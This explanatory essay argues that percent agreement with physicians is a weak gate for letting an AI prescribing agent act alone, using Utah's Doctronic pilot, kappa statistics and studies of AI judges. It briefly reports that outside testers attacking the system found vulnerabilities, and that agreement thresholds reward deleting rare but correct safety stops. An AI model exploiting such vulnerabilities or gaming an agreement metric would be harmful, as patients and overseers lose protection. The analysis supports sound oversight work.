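# Why percent agreement with human experts is a poor test for letting an AI agent act alone

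## How agreement with experts is used to decide when an AI may act alone

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy or paying an insurance claim, as well as producing text or predictions. Where a wrong action can hurt someone, organizations usually start with prior review, in which the agent proposes an action and a qualified person must approve it before it happens. Without prior review, the agent's decision takes effect immediately. People may still check every decision or a sample of them later, but by then a patient may already have the medication.

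To decide whether an AI agent still needs prior review, a developer or regulator can record how often it reaches the same decision as the experts who check every case. Once that share is high enough, the checking stops or gets lighter. A rule of this kind is an agreement gate. Utah, which has let several companies try out AI prescribing, normally uses one. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinical tool ordinarily begins under prior review, and monitoring becomes lighter only once the tool's decisions match those of the reviewing clinicians at a specified numerical rate. The rule depends on the inference that an agent that nearly always decides as experts do will be safe when no expert is checking.

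### What an agreement rate counts

Suppose that in every case the agent and the expert can each proceed (renew the prescription) or stop, which includes handing the case to a person. Each case then falls into one of four cells.

| | Expert proceeds | Expert stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent proceeds** | a: both proceed | b: miss |
| **Agent stops** | c: false alarm | d: both stop |

Percent agreement, also called raw agreement or concordance, is the share of cases in which the two decisions match: (a + d) / (a + b + c + d).

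A stop case is one where the right decision is to stop or hand over to a person. A miss is a stop case that the agent lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless case that the agent stops or hands over. The table records only what the expert decided, so labeling cell b "misses" and cell c "false alarms" assumes that the expert was right. The reference standard is whatever the scorer treats as the right answer. It can be one physician's decision, a panel's decision, or what later happened to the patient.

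The formula counts misses (b) and false alarms (c) equally. Suppose two agents handle the same 1,000 renewal requests. One produces 10 misses and 20 false alarms, and the other produces 20 misses and 10 false alarms. Both score 97%, though the second agent let through twice as many requests that it should have stopped. The agents differ in their miss rate, which is misses divided by the number of stop cases, or b / (b + d).

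### The Doctronic contract

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Working with the agency that regulates a field, the office can temporarily waive a state rule for one company to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. Its first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with physicians. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

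Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025, and the state made the program public in January 2026 with *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The signed agreement is published under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Under its terms, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, an electronic network for prescription records. It then asks the patient whether the drug still works, whether the usual laboratory tests are up to date, and about any side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. Finally, it applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or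 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

The original list had 192 drugs. Many, such as vitamin E, are very low-risk, but it also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. A later change to the contract removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a headache drug. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes the system as an autonomous AI agent. That description fits the final stage the contract permits better than the first stage.

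Physicians withdraw in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every decision, but afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of outcomes.

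The contract sets three benchmarks for the first phase: the "physician concordance rate", which is the agreement between the AI and the reviewing physician; the share of eligible requests that the AI approves; and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully. It sets no threshold for any of them, so the state judges whether Doctronic passes, informed by the agreement rate, rather than applying the numeric rule that the office describes as its usual practice. The contract does improve on a single agreement rate by requiring Doctronic to report its agreement with physicians separately for requests the AI accepted and requests it denied, which keeps the two kinds of disagreement apart.

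Some press reports give the figure of 250 as a total, and others as a number for each class of drug. Both were correct at different times. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions overall, but under a later amendment each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. (The signed contract counts patients rather than prescriptions.) The office must still approve each advance. The amendment made the rule stricter, because under the old one a long run of easy blood-pressure renewals could have allowed the pilot to advance for anticoagulants as well.

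### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's application relied on an earlier study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat and colleagues), which compared the AI's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. According to the contract, which has the company's proposal attached, the top diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan aligned in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of cases. Both of Doctronic's co-founders are among the study's eight authors.

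Deseret News (2026) listed the 99.2% figure, rounded to 99%, among the key points of its story on the launch. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Utah officials said the analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead.

Agreement in urgent care is fairly weak evidence about renewals. In urgent care, the clinician has to work out what a new complaint is and what to do about it. In a renewal, the diagnosis and drug are already settled, and the clinician has to notice the occasional patient whose prescription should not simply be renewed. An agent could be good at diagnosing and treating new complaints but poor at spotting these patients. The two percentages also come from the same 500 encounters, and they differ by 18 points because "same diagnosis" is a stricter test than "aligned treatment plan". Any agreement rate depends on how finely the scorers divide up the possible decisions, and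 they can usually find a coarser division that makes the rate look better.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as confirmatory laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

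Multiplying these out fills the two-by-two table, with each cell as a share of all cases:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | 65.5% | 6.5% |
| **AI escalates** | 8.7% | 19.3% |

Overall percent agreement was therefore about 85%. But physicians held back from renewing in 25.8% of all cases, and the AI had recommended renewal in a quarter of those. If the physicians were right each time, the AI's miss rate was 25%.

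The 25% figure does not estimate how often the AI would have harmed someone, because a physician who asks for a blood test has not found the renewal dangerous. A second physician mostly disagreed with those requests for more information, which raises the approval figure from 91% to 97% if either physician's approval counts. The 25% calculation also assumes that physicians would have renewed in every case they called overly cautious. Even with these limits, the same data produce two very different figures, 25% and 91%.

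The reliability of these percentages depends on the number of cases, which neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare also describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but the signed contract has physicians review every case in that phase, and the office's list of amendments includes no such change.

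About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases of disagreement on a published risk scale, and none was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the guardrails would substantially limit harm to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A physician had to authorize every prescription in that period, so the safety record doesn't show how the AI would have done without one.

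The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation for the medical board, summarized the data by stating that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. It also announced an independent evaluation. Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision by the office.

### The medical board's objection

The sharpest criticism came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), a state body that advises on the licensing of physicians. In a letter to the office dated April 20, 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board recommended that the state suspend the program immediately. It objected that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also argued that physicians use renewals to adjust doses, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure that the drug still works. A patient who keeps refilling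 without such an assessment, it said, may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. They described the medical interview the AI must conduct, the automatic escalation of complex cases, the monthly reports, and their power to cancel the pilot. They also invited the board to review the data with them, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics".

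The reply is convincing about the first phase but much less so about the later ones. The board was worried about an AI renewing prescriptions without a physician, and having a physician involved in phase one does not address that. For the later phases, the state answered that the AI must first show consistent safety in phase one, but the evidence it offered to share was largely an agreement rate. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in a joint letter to the board's chair that concordance rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

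The board's letter, however, contains no data and identifies no case in which the AI erred. It describes how careful physicians handle renewals, whereas in ordinary practice, according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew without any interaction with the patient. If that is the real alternative, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement even if it sometimes misses something. Relations between the office and the board have since improved, and they now run a joint working group on new proposals.

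### Gates with numbers in them

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covered four such pilots by October 2026, and two of the newer ones have explicit pass marks. Legion Health's AI renews maintenance drugs for mental health conditions, such as antidepressants. According to a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet, it must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before the prescription goes out. It must then reach more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. The kind of disagreement doesn't matter, so four needless escalations would count the same as four renewals for patients in a manic episode. Doctronic's early figures would fall far short of these pass marks, although its drug list is much broader and the comparison is rough.

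Nolla Health's pilot goes beyond renewals by letting its AI diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels for it. At first, two physicians independently review every prescription. The pilot can switch to weekly reviews after the fact only if there is at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases and the AI misses no hard stops, which are conditions that must always halt the process, such as pregnancy or severe acne. In the long run, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month, and a severe adverse event returns the pilot to full prior review. The agreement threshold is lower than Legion's, but the test is stricter in one respect because missed hard stops are counted separately and none are allowed.

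### Why agreement gates are attractive

Regulators keep using this kind of rule for good reasons. Physicians already decide every case during prior review, so measuring the agreement rate takes little more than record-keeping. Waiting for health outcomes would take far longer, and an outcome is often hard to trace to one renewal. A legislator or a patient can also understand "doctors agreed with it 98 times out of 100" without training in statistics, and a company knows before it starts what rate it has to reach.

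The gate also resembles how medicine already handles new physicians. A supervisor checks a trainee's decisions closely at first, then less once most of them match what the supervisor would have decided. Utah's slides to the medical board list a "digital residency" among the possible long-term models for regulating AI. The analogy is imperfect because a supervisor also hears the trainee's reasoning and has years of examinations to go on, but it makes the gate look like an extension of normal practice rather than an experiment.

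Perhaps the best argument for the gate is that it can expose a bad system. If an agent often disagrees with competent physicians on routine renewals, something is wrong with either the agent or the physicians, and someone should find out before the physicians stop reviewing its decisions. People can also study each disagreement, as Utah did when it had disagreements scored for risk. A low agreement rate is therefore quite informative, but letting an agent act alone because of a high rate still needs to be justified.

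Keeping prior review indefinitely also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of their area, and patients who can't get a prescription renewed in time may go without their drugs. If physicians must approve every decision, the agent saves them little time.

### What the inference needs

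The inference is that the agent reached the experts' decision at a high rate in the cases they reviewed, so it can decide future cases alone without causing an unacceptable amount of serious harm. This conclusion requires at least seven premises beyond the agreement rate.

1. The agreement goes beyond chance. If an agent and a physician both approve nearly every request, they will match most of the time even if neither has read the file.

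2. The reviewed cases are representative. They must contain the same mix of easy and hard cases, and the same share and kinds of stop cases, as the agent will meet once it is alone. Utah's move to counting by medication group helps with this, but only between groups. A group can still pass on 250 straightforward patients.

3. The errors cost about the same. Percent agreement gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. For a vitamin that may be near enough to the truth. For an anticoagulant, an unnecessary call to a physician and a renewal for a patient who has started to bleed are not remotely equal.

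4. There are enough cases. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals will probably not turn up in the first 250, however carefully the physicians look.

5. The reference standard is sound. Agreement with an expert is evidence of a right decision only to the extent that the expert is right. A physician who waves renewals through is an easy person to agree with.

6. The reviewers are independent. Their decisions have to be ones they would have reached without the agent. In the Doctronic pilot, the physicians were assessing a recommendation already in front of them, on the basis of information that the AI had gathered, and they worked for the company.

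7. Things stay as they were. An agreement rate describes one version of an agent, one group of reviewers and one population of patients over one period. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, given the overly cautious escalations, the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. That might well be an improvement, but the physicians' 91% would then belong to a system that no longer exists.

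## Agreement that would arise by chance

If an AI agent and a physician each decide the same 100 renewal requests, and we then shuffle the physician's decisions randomly among the patients, many of the decisions will still match because both raters approve most requests. Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept its own overall approval rate but decided without regard to the case. Only agreement above this level is evidence of discernment, the ability to tell patients who should get a renewal from those who shouldn't.

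### From the margins to kappa

Calculating chance agreement takes only the row and column totals of the two-by-two table, which statisticians call its margins. With n cases in all, the agent proceeds in a share (a + b)/n of them and the expert in a share (a + c)/n. If the two decisions are independent, the probability that both proceed on the same case is the product of those shares. The probability that both stop is the product of the two stopping shares. Adding the two gives

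chance agreement = (a + b)/n × (a + c)/n + (c + d)/n × (b + d)/n

Two raters who each approve half the cases will agree by chance 50% of the time. If each approves 80%, chance agreement rises to 68%, because they would both approve 64% of the cases and both reject 4%.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. His coefficient, kappa, is the agreement above chance as a fraction of the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

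kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The division matters because a high chance level leaves little room for improvement. Raters who agree in 75% of cases when chance gives 50% have made half the possible improvement over chance, and so have raters who agree in 84% when chance gives 68%. Both pairs get a kappa of 0.5. A kappa of 1 means the raters agreed in every case, 0 means they agreed as often as chance would produce, and a negative value means they agreed less often than that.

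For a two-by-two table, some algebra turns the formula into

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

Swapping b and c changes nothing here. Kappa therefore has the same blind spot as percent agreement, in that a miss lowers it no more than a false alarm does. (A variant called weighted kappa lets the analyst penalize some disagreements more than others.)

### The Utah pilot as 100 cases

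The percentages TechTarget reported for the first five months of the Doctronic pilot are enough to calculate kappa. The table shows them as counts out of 100 cases, with the counts expected by chance alone in parentheses.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal** | 65.5 (53.4) | 6.5 (18.6) | 72 |
| **AI escalates** | 8.7 (20.8) | 19.3 (7.2) | 28 |
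| **Total** | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 65.5% + 19.3% = 84.8%, and chance agreement is 53.4% + 7.2% = 60.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) = 0.61, which means the AI's agreement with the physicians was about three fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

This estimate uses published percentages rounded to whole numbers, but the rounding could move kappa only between about 0.60 and 0.63. It also assumes, as before, that physicians would have renewed in every case they called "overly cautious". The state's data sheet, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Doc in a Box* (2026), supports this reading. It describes the escalations that physicians endorsed as ones where "more information was needed to authorize a renewal", so physicians presumably had enough information in the others. If physicians would still have withheld renewal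 in half of the "overly cautious" cases, kappa would be about 0.74.

Kappa rises to about 0.71 if approval by either the first or the second physician counts as agreement, which is how the 97% figure was produced. But this scoring is lenient, because a second physician reviews the AI's recommendation when the first rejects it, while the published figures include no second review of the cases where the first physician agreed.

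It is also unclear which requests the percentages leave out. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data from Doctronic's reports to the state, published by the Utah radio station KUER. In those data, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests from January through September, or about a quarter, compared with 72% in the five-month results. The periods differ, and some requests may never have reached a clinical decision. Until someone reconciles the two figures, the kappa of 0.61 describes the cases behind the five-month percentages but may not describe the whole service.

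### Other definitions of chance

Cohen's kappa is one of several coefficients that correct for chance agreement. They differ in whose ratings they use to estimate chance agreement and in the kinds of data they can handle.

| Coefficient | What counts as chance | Data it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own rates of yes and no | Two raters who both judge every case |
| Scott's pi | The two raters' rates, averaged | Two raters who both judge every case |
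| Fleiss' kappa | The average rates of all the raters | A fixed number of raters per case, who can be different people each time |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pairs of ratings drawn at random from the whole pool | Any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered or numerical scales as well as categories |

The choice hardly matters for Utah, because the AI and the physicians approved at nearly the same rate (72% and 74%), so Scott's pi is also 0.61. It matters more when an agent approves much more often than the expert. Suppose a physician would renew in 60 of 100 cases, while the agent renews in those 60 and in 30 more. They agree 70% of the time. Cohen's formula uses the agent's own 90% approval rate and puts chance agreement at 58%, which makes kappa 0.29. Scott's formula uses the raters' average approval rate, 75%, for both of them and puts chance agreement at 62.5%, which makes pi 0.20.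 Someone worried about an agent that approves too readily might prefer Scott's version, since it gives a lower score when the raters' approval rates differ.

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. It takes the share of rater pairs who agree on each case, then averages those shares over all cases. An analyst could apply it to Nolla Health's acne pilot, where two physicians independently review each prescription, by treating the AI as a third rater. But the result would describe agreement among all three, so it could stay fairly high if the physicians usually agreed with each other, even if the AI often differed from both.

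Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters, two categories and many cases, it is almost the same as Scott's pi. Its main advantage is that it can include cases that only some of the reviewers rated, which occur in real reviews.

### What happened when researchers corrected AI judges for chance

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade the output of other AI systems in place of a person. They usually validate the judge by its raw agreement with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. One benchmark was MT-Bench, where the judge sees two chatbot answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judges' exact match (percent agreement) with human experts ran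 from 79% to 85%, but their kappas ran from only 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than exact match for every judge, including the newest models.

A gap that size would be alarming for anyone relying on percent agreement, but Norman and colleagues' explanation for it doesn't work. They attribute it to chance agreement of about one third, which is what three equally common verdicts would produce. At that level, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78, not the roughly 0.48 they report. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%, which three equally common verdicts can't produce.

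By Cohen's formula, percent agreement should exceed kappa by chance agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The table below gives this difference for the average exact match on each benchmark, assuming the available answers are equally common.

| Benchmark | Average exact match | Expected gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, three verdicts | 83% | 8 points | 39 points |
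| JudgeBench, two verdicts | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench, two verdicts | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

On JudgeBench and RewardBench, the reported gaps are close to what the formula predicts. Only MT-Bench, where human raters could declare a tie, is far off, probably because of how the measures are defined. Norman and colleagues confirm in their appendices that they calculate exact match only on comparisons where the human picked a winner. They also state that kappa follows the standard formula for two raters, but they don't specify whether it excludes ties too. If kappa includes ties, the two numbers describe different sets of cases.

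A rough reconstruction fits this reading well. Suppose the human raters call a fifth of all comparisons ties, the AI judge never does, and the judge agrees with the raters on 83% of the rest. Agreement over all comparisons is then 0.8 × 0.83, or 66%. Chance agreement is 40%, because the judge can never match a human tie. Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.40) / 0.60, or about 0.44, which matches the average Norman and colleagues found. Of the 39-point gap between 83% agreement and this kappa, about 17 points would come from leaving out the ties and about 22 from chance.

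The original MT-Bench study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion. In it, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six chatbots. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with 85% of their votes when ties were excluded and 66% when ties were included. Excluding ties removed 484 of 1,343 votes. If random guessing is right half the time without ties and a third of the time with them, the chance-corrected scores are 0.70 and 0.49. The second is well within the range Norman and colleagues report for kappa.

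AI judges also seem to declare ties rarely. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie for only 4.25% of single-turn queries and often missed the ties that people had declared. Including queries that people called ties therefore adds many disagreements.

Norman and colleagues' advice to publish kappa next to any exact-match figure is still sound. On JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B matched the answer key 66% of the time, but random guessing between the two options would match half the time, and the model's kappa was 0.28. The MT-Bench result shows a separate problem, which is that percent agreement depends on which cases are included in the denominator. That choice also explains the difference between Utah's 91% and 85%.

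### Agreement rates in healthcare

Medical studies of AI judges report similar figures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which a language model graded clinical text or other medical output. Thirteen of them gave a rate of agreement with human experts, ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. These judges graded the work of other systems and took no action on a patient, so the figures are at best indirect evidence about agents.

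Chance agreement makes these rates hard to compare even with each other. The lowest, 0.66, came from a task where the judge chose among four labels for how well a medical term matched a database entry. If the four labels were equally common, chance agreement was 25%, and 0.66 is as much of an improvement on chance as 77% would be on an evenly split yes-or-no task. Ranking the studies by raw agreement therefore penalizes those with more detailed categories.

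Ten studies reported Cohen's kappa, with values from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. The median agreement of 0.83 comes from a different group of studies, so the five-point difference between the medians is not a measure of how much agreement arose by chance. In one study that reported both measures for the same data, agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

Kappa falls when one rating category dominates, and Li and colleagues offer that study as an example. But one category need not have dominated here. With agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, chance agreement is about 51%, and an even split between two categories would already give 50%. If the ratings had more than two levels, reaching 51% would require some concentration in one of them, so the explanation could still be right. Either way, an ordinary level of chance agreement is enough to reduce 0.80 to 0.59.

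The review also describes a study that closely parallels Utah's 97%. An AI judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of the experts in only 51%. Matching at least one expert becomes easier with each expert added.

### Why the usual labels can't set a threshold

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect". A regulator who wants a better measure than percent agreement might require "substantial" or "almost perfect" agreement before letting an AI agent act without a physician.

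Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. They wanted a vocabulary for discussing an example and did not base the cutoffs on the consequences of an error. In 2012, Mary McHugh proposed a stricter scale for health research, on which agreement is "moderate" from 0.60 to 0.79 and "strong" only from 0.80. Utah's 0.61 is therefore "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but "moderate" on McHugh's. It is also at a boundary on the Landis and Koch scale, so rounding in the published percentages could change which word applies.

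An agent whose agreement with experts is rated "almost perfect" can still wrongly approve many renewals. Suppose that 26 of 100 patients should not get a renewal, about the share in Utah, and that the agent has a kappa of 0.81, which is high enough for that label. If it wrongly approves as many patients as it wrongly refuses, it approves 3.7 of the 26, or one in seven. If it never wrongly refuses anyone, it can approve 6.7 of the 26, or about a quarter, with the same kappa. The label also doesn't reflect how risky the drug is, so it would be the same for vitamin E as for a blood thinner.

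### The objection that experts do not guess

Critics of kappa argue that the chance agreement it discounts doesn't actually occur, because a physician who renews a prescription has normally read the file. Nobody in the Utah pilot was approving 74% of patients at random. The approval rate may also reflect the raters' skill. If 74% of patients should get their renewals, two excellent raters will both approve about 74%, and kappa will use those accurate rates to calculate how much agreement to discount.

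The objection is right that Utah's chance agreement of 61% does not mean that 61 of the 100 decisions were guesses, or that only the remaining matches reflect judgment. The baseline also depends partly on how chance is defined. If chance meant a coin toss for each case, as in the random baseline of Zheng and colleagues, Utah's kappa would be about 0.70 instead of 0.61. And kappa can drop close to zero when nearly every case has the same right answer, even if the raters seldom disagree.

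Kappa applies even if nobody guessed, because it compares the observed agreement with the agreement an agent would reach if it ignored the patient. Software that approved a random 72% of requests would match Utah's physicians 61% of the time. Software that approved everything would match them 74% of the time, and its kappa would be zero. The AI matched them 85% of the time, 11 points more than the software that approved everything.

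An AI system can also decide partly on irrelevant grounds without any randomness. When Norman and colleagues gave the model Qwen 3 8B the same comparisons several times, its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent, with a reliability of 0.99. Yet it chose the answer in one position far more often than the other, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Its verdicts therefore depended partly on position, which has nothing to do with the quality of the answers. A match with a human expert that comes about this way is a coincidence for the purpose of deciding whether to let an agent act alone.

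Kappa is therefore most useful for ruling agents out. A value near zero means that the agent's decisions carry little information about the expert's, even if percent agreement is high, and an agent should not be allowed to act alone on that evidence. A clearly positive value shows that the two sets of decisions are related. In Utah, this relation is clear without kappa, since physicians held back in 69% of the cases that the AI escalated and in only 9% of those it recommended renewing. This is good evidence that the AI has some ability to tell the cases apart, although physicians who relied on its recommendations would have produced the same pattern.

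Kappa corrects for how often each rater gives each answer but not for how hard the cases are, so it is harder to tell how far the agent's discernment extends. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened. An agent in Utah could similarly have a kappa of 0.61 while catching every obvious stop case and missing every subtle one. Separating the cases by difficulty would help. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which examines AI judges of software engineering work, recommends reporting agreement separately by how much the human raters agreed with each other, beside the score of a human judged the same way. It also recommends keeping human review for the contested items.

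A single kappa can be misleading because a model's agreement with humans can vary widely with the material it checks. In one example from the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but 0.24 when it checked altered versions.

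## When nearly every case has the same right answer

Most renewal requests are routine, so an agent's agreement rate mainly measures how it handles routine requests. The stop cases are the reason for having a physician check the agent, but they may barely affect the rate, depending on their share of all cases. Physicians in the Doctronic pilot held back in about a quarter of cases, largely because they wanted more information. Requests that would seriously harm a patient if renewed are presumably much rarer.

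### Two agents and 1,000 requests

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are stop cases, and the expert reviewer recognizes all 10. Agent A approves every request. Agent B catches 8 of the 10 stop cases and raises 12 false alarms.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Both proceed (a) | 990 | 978 |
| Misses (b) | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms (c) | 0 | 12 |
| Both stop (d) | 0 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 99.0% | 98.6% |

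Agent A scores higher on agreement without reading any of the requests. A rule requiring 99% agreement would let it act alone and keep agent B's actions subject to prior review.

Agent A matches the expert on every harmless request, including the 12 that agent B wrongly stops, and misses the 8 stop cases that agent B catches, so it scores higher. In general, approving everything scores higher than any agent whose false alarms outnumber its catches. Agent B has a good record on harmless requests, wrongly stopping only 1.2% of them, but there are 99 harmless requests for every stop case, so its false alarms still outnumber its catches.

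In the next table, only the prevalence changes. Agent B's miss rate stays at 20% and its false-alarm rate (false alarms divided by harmless cases) stays at 1.2%.

| Prevalence of stop cases | Agent A's agreement | Agent B's agreement | Agent B's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 89.4% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 90% | 96.9% | 0.82 |
| 1% | 99% | 98.6% | 0.53 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 0.11 |

Agent A has a higher agreement rate than agent B when fewer than about 1.5% of requests are stop cases. Legion Health's second gate in Utah requires more than 99% agreement on 1,000 requests, so it allows at most nine disagreements. If those requests included nine or fewer stop cases, software that approved everything would pass, while agent B would fail with 14 disagreements.

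Nobody would knowingly deploy agent A, but a developer can make an agent more like it through a series of small changes. Suppose an agent has a rule that stops any request involving a certain drug interaction, and the rule is wrong more often than it is right. Deleting the rule raises the agreement rate, even if the few correct stops were the ones that kept patients out of hospital. A developer who has to reach an agreement threshold therefore has a reason to delete it.

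### The same agents on other measures

Statisticians have proposed many alternatives to percent agreement. Here are the two agents' scores on seven measures, all calculated from the table of 1,000 requests.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| Bangdiwala's B-statistic | 0.990 | 0.986 |
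| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on stopping | 0 | 0.53 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.79 |

Four of the seven measures rank the useless agent higher. Statisticians proposed three of those four (PABAK, AC1 and the B-statistic) to fix kappa's faults, so a regulator who followed the advice to replace kappa could end up with a measure that has the same fault as percent agreement.

### Kappa's two paradoxes

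These faults are two paradoxes that Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990. One is that two raters can agree in most cases and still have a low kappa if one answer dominates. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with invented counts that mimic a published study of joint damage. Two rheumatologists compare pairs of X-rays from 46 patients and decide whether the damage has progressed. They see progression in 80% of patients when they know which X-ray came first, but in only 37% when they don't know. They agree on 38 of the 46 patients both times. But kappa is 0.45 when they know the order and 0.63 when they don't, because chance agreement is 69% with the lopsided answers and 53% with the more even ones.

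The other paradox is that kappa can rise when the raters' disagreements all go in the same direction. Suppose an agent and a physician both approve 70 of 100 requests, both stop 10, and disagree about the remaining 20. If the 20 are half misses and half false alarms, kappa is 0.38. If all 20 are misses, kappa rises to 0.41, even though the agent lets through 20 of 30 stop cases rather than 10 of 20. Kappa rises because the two approval rates have moved apart, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the effect. In this example, Scott's pi stays at 0.38 because it uses the average of the two rates.

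For an agreement gate, the second paradox is the more worrying one. It means that kappa can improve as an agent becomes more permissive.

### Four attempts at a remedy

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy, in a companion paper the same year, was to stop looking for a single number. They proposed reporting agreement separately for each answer:

agreement on stopping = 2d / (2d + b + c)

agreement on proceeding = 2a / (2a + b + c)

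The first formula gives the probability that, when a randomly chosen rater stops a case, the other rater stops it too. Agent A scores 0 on stopping and 0.995 on proceeding, while agent B scores 0.53 and 0.993. B is much better on stopping and almost equal on proceeding, yet percent agreement ranks A higher. de Vet and colleagues also favor this pair of numbers for clinicians. In their lopsided sample, the rheumatologists' agreement was 89% on progression but only 56% on its absence, so when one of them found no progression, the chance that the other agreed was only slightly better than even.

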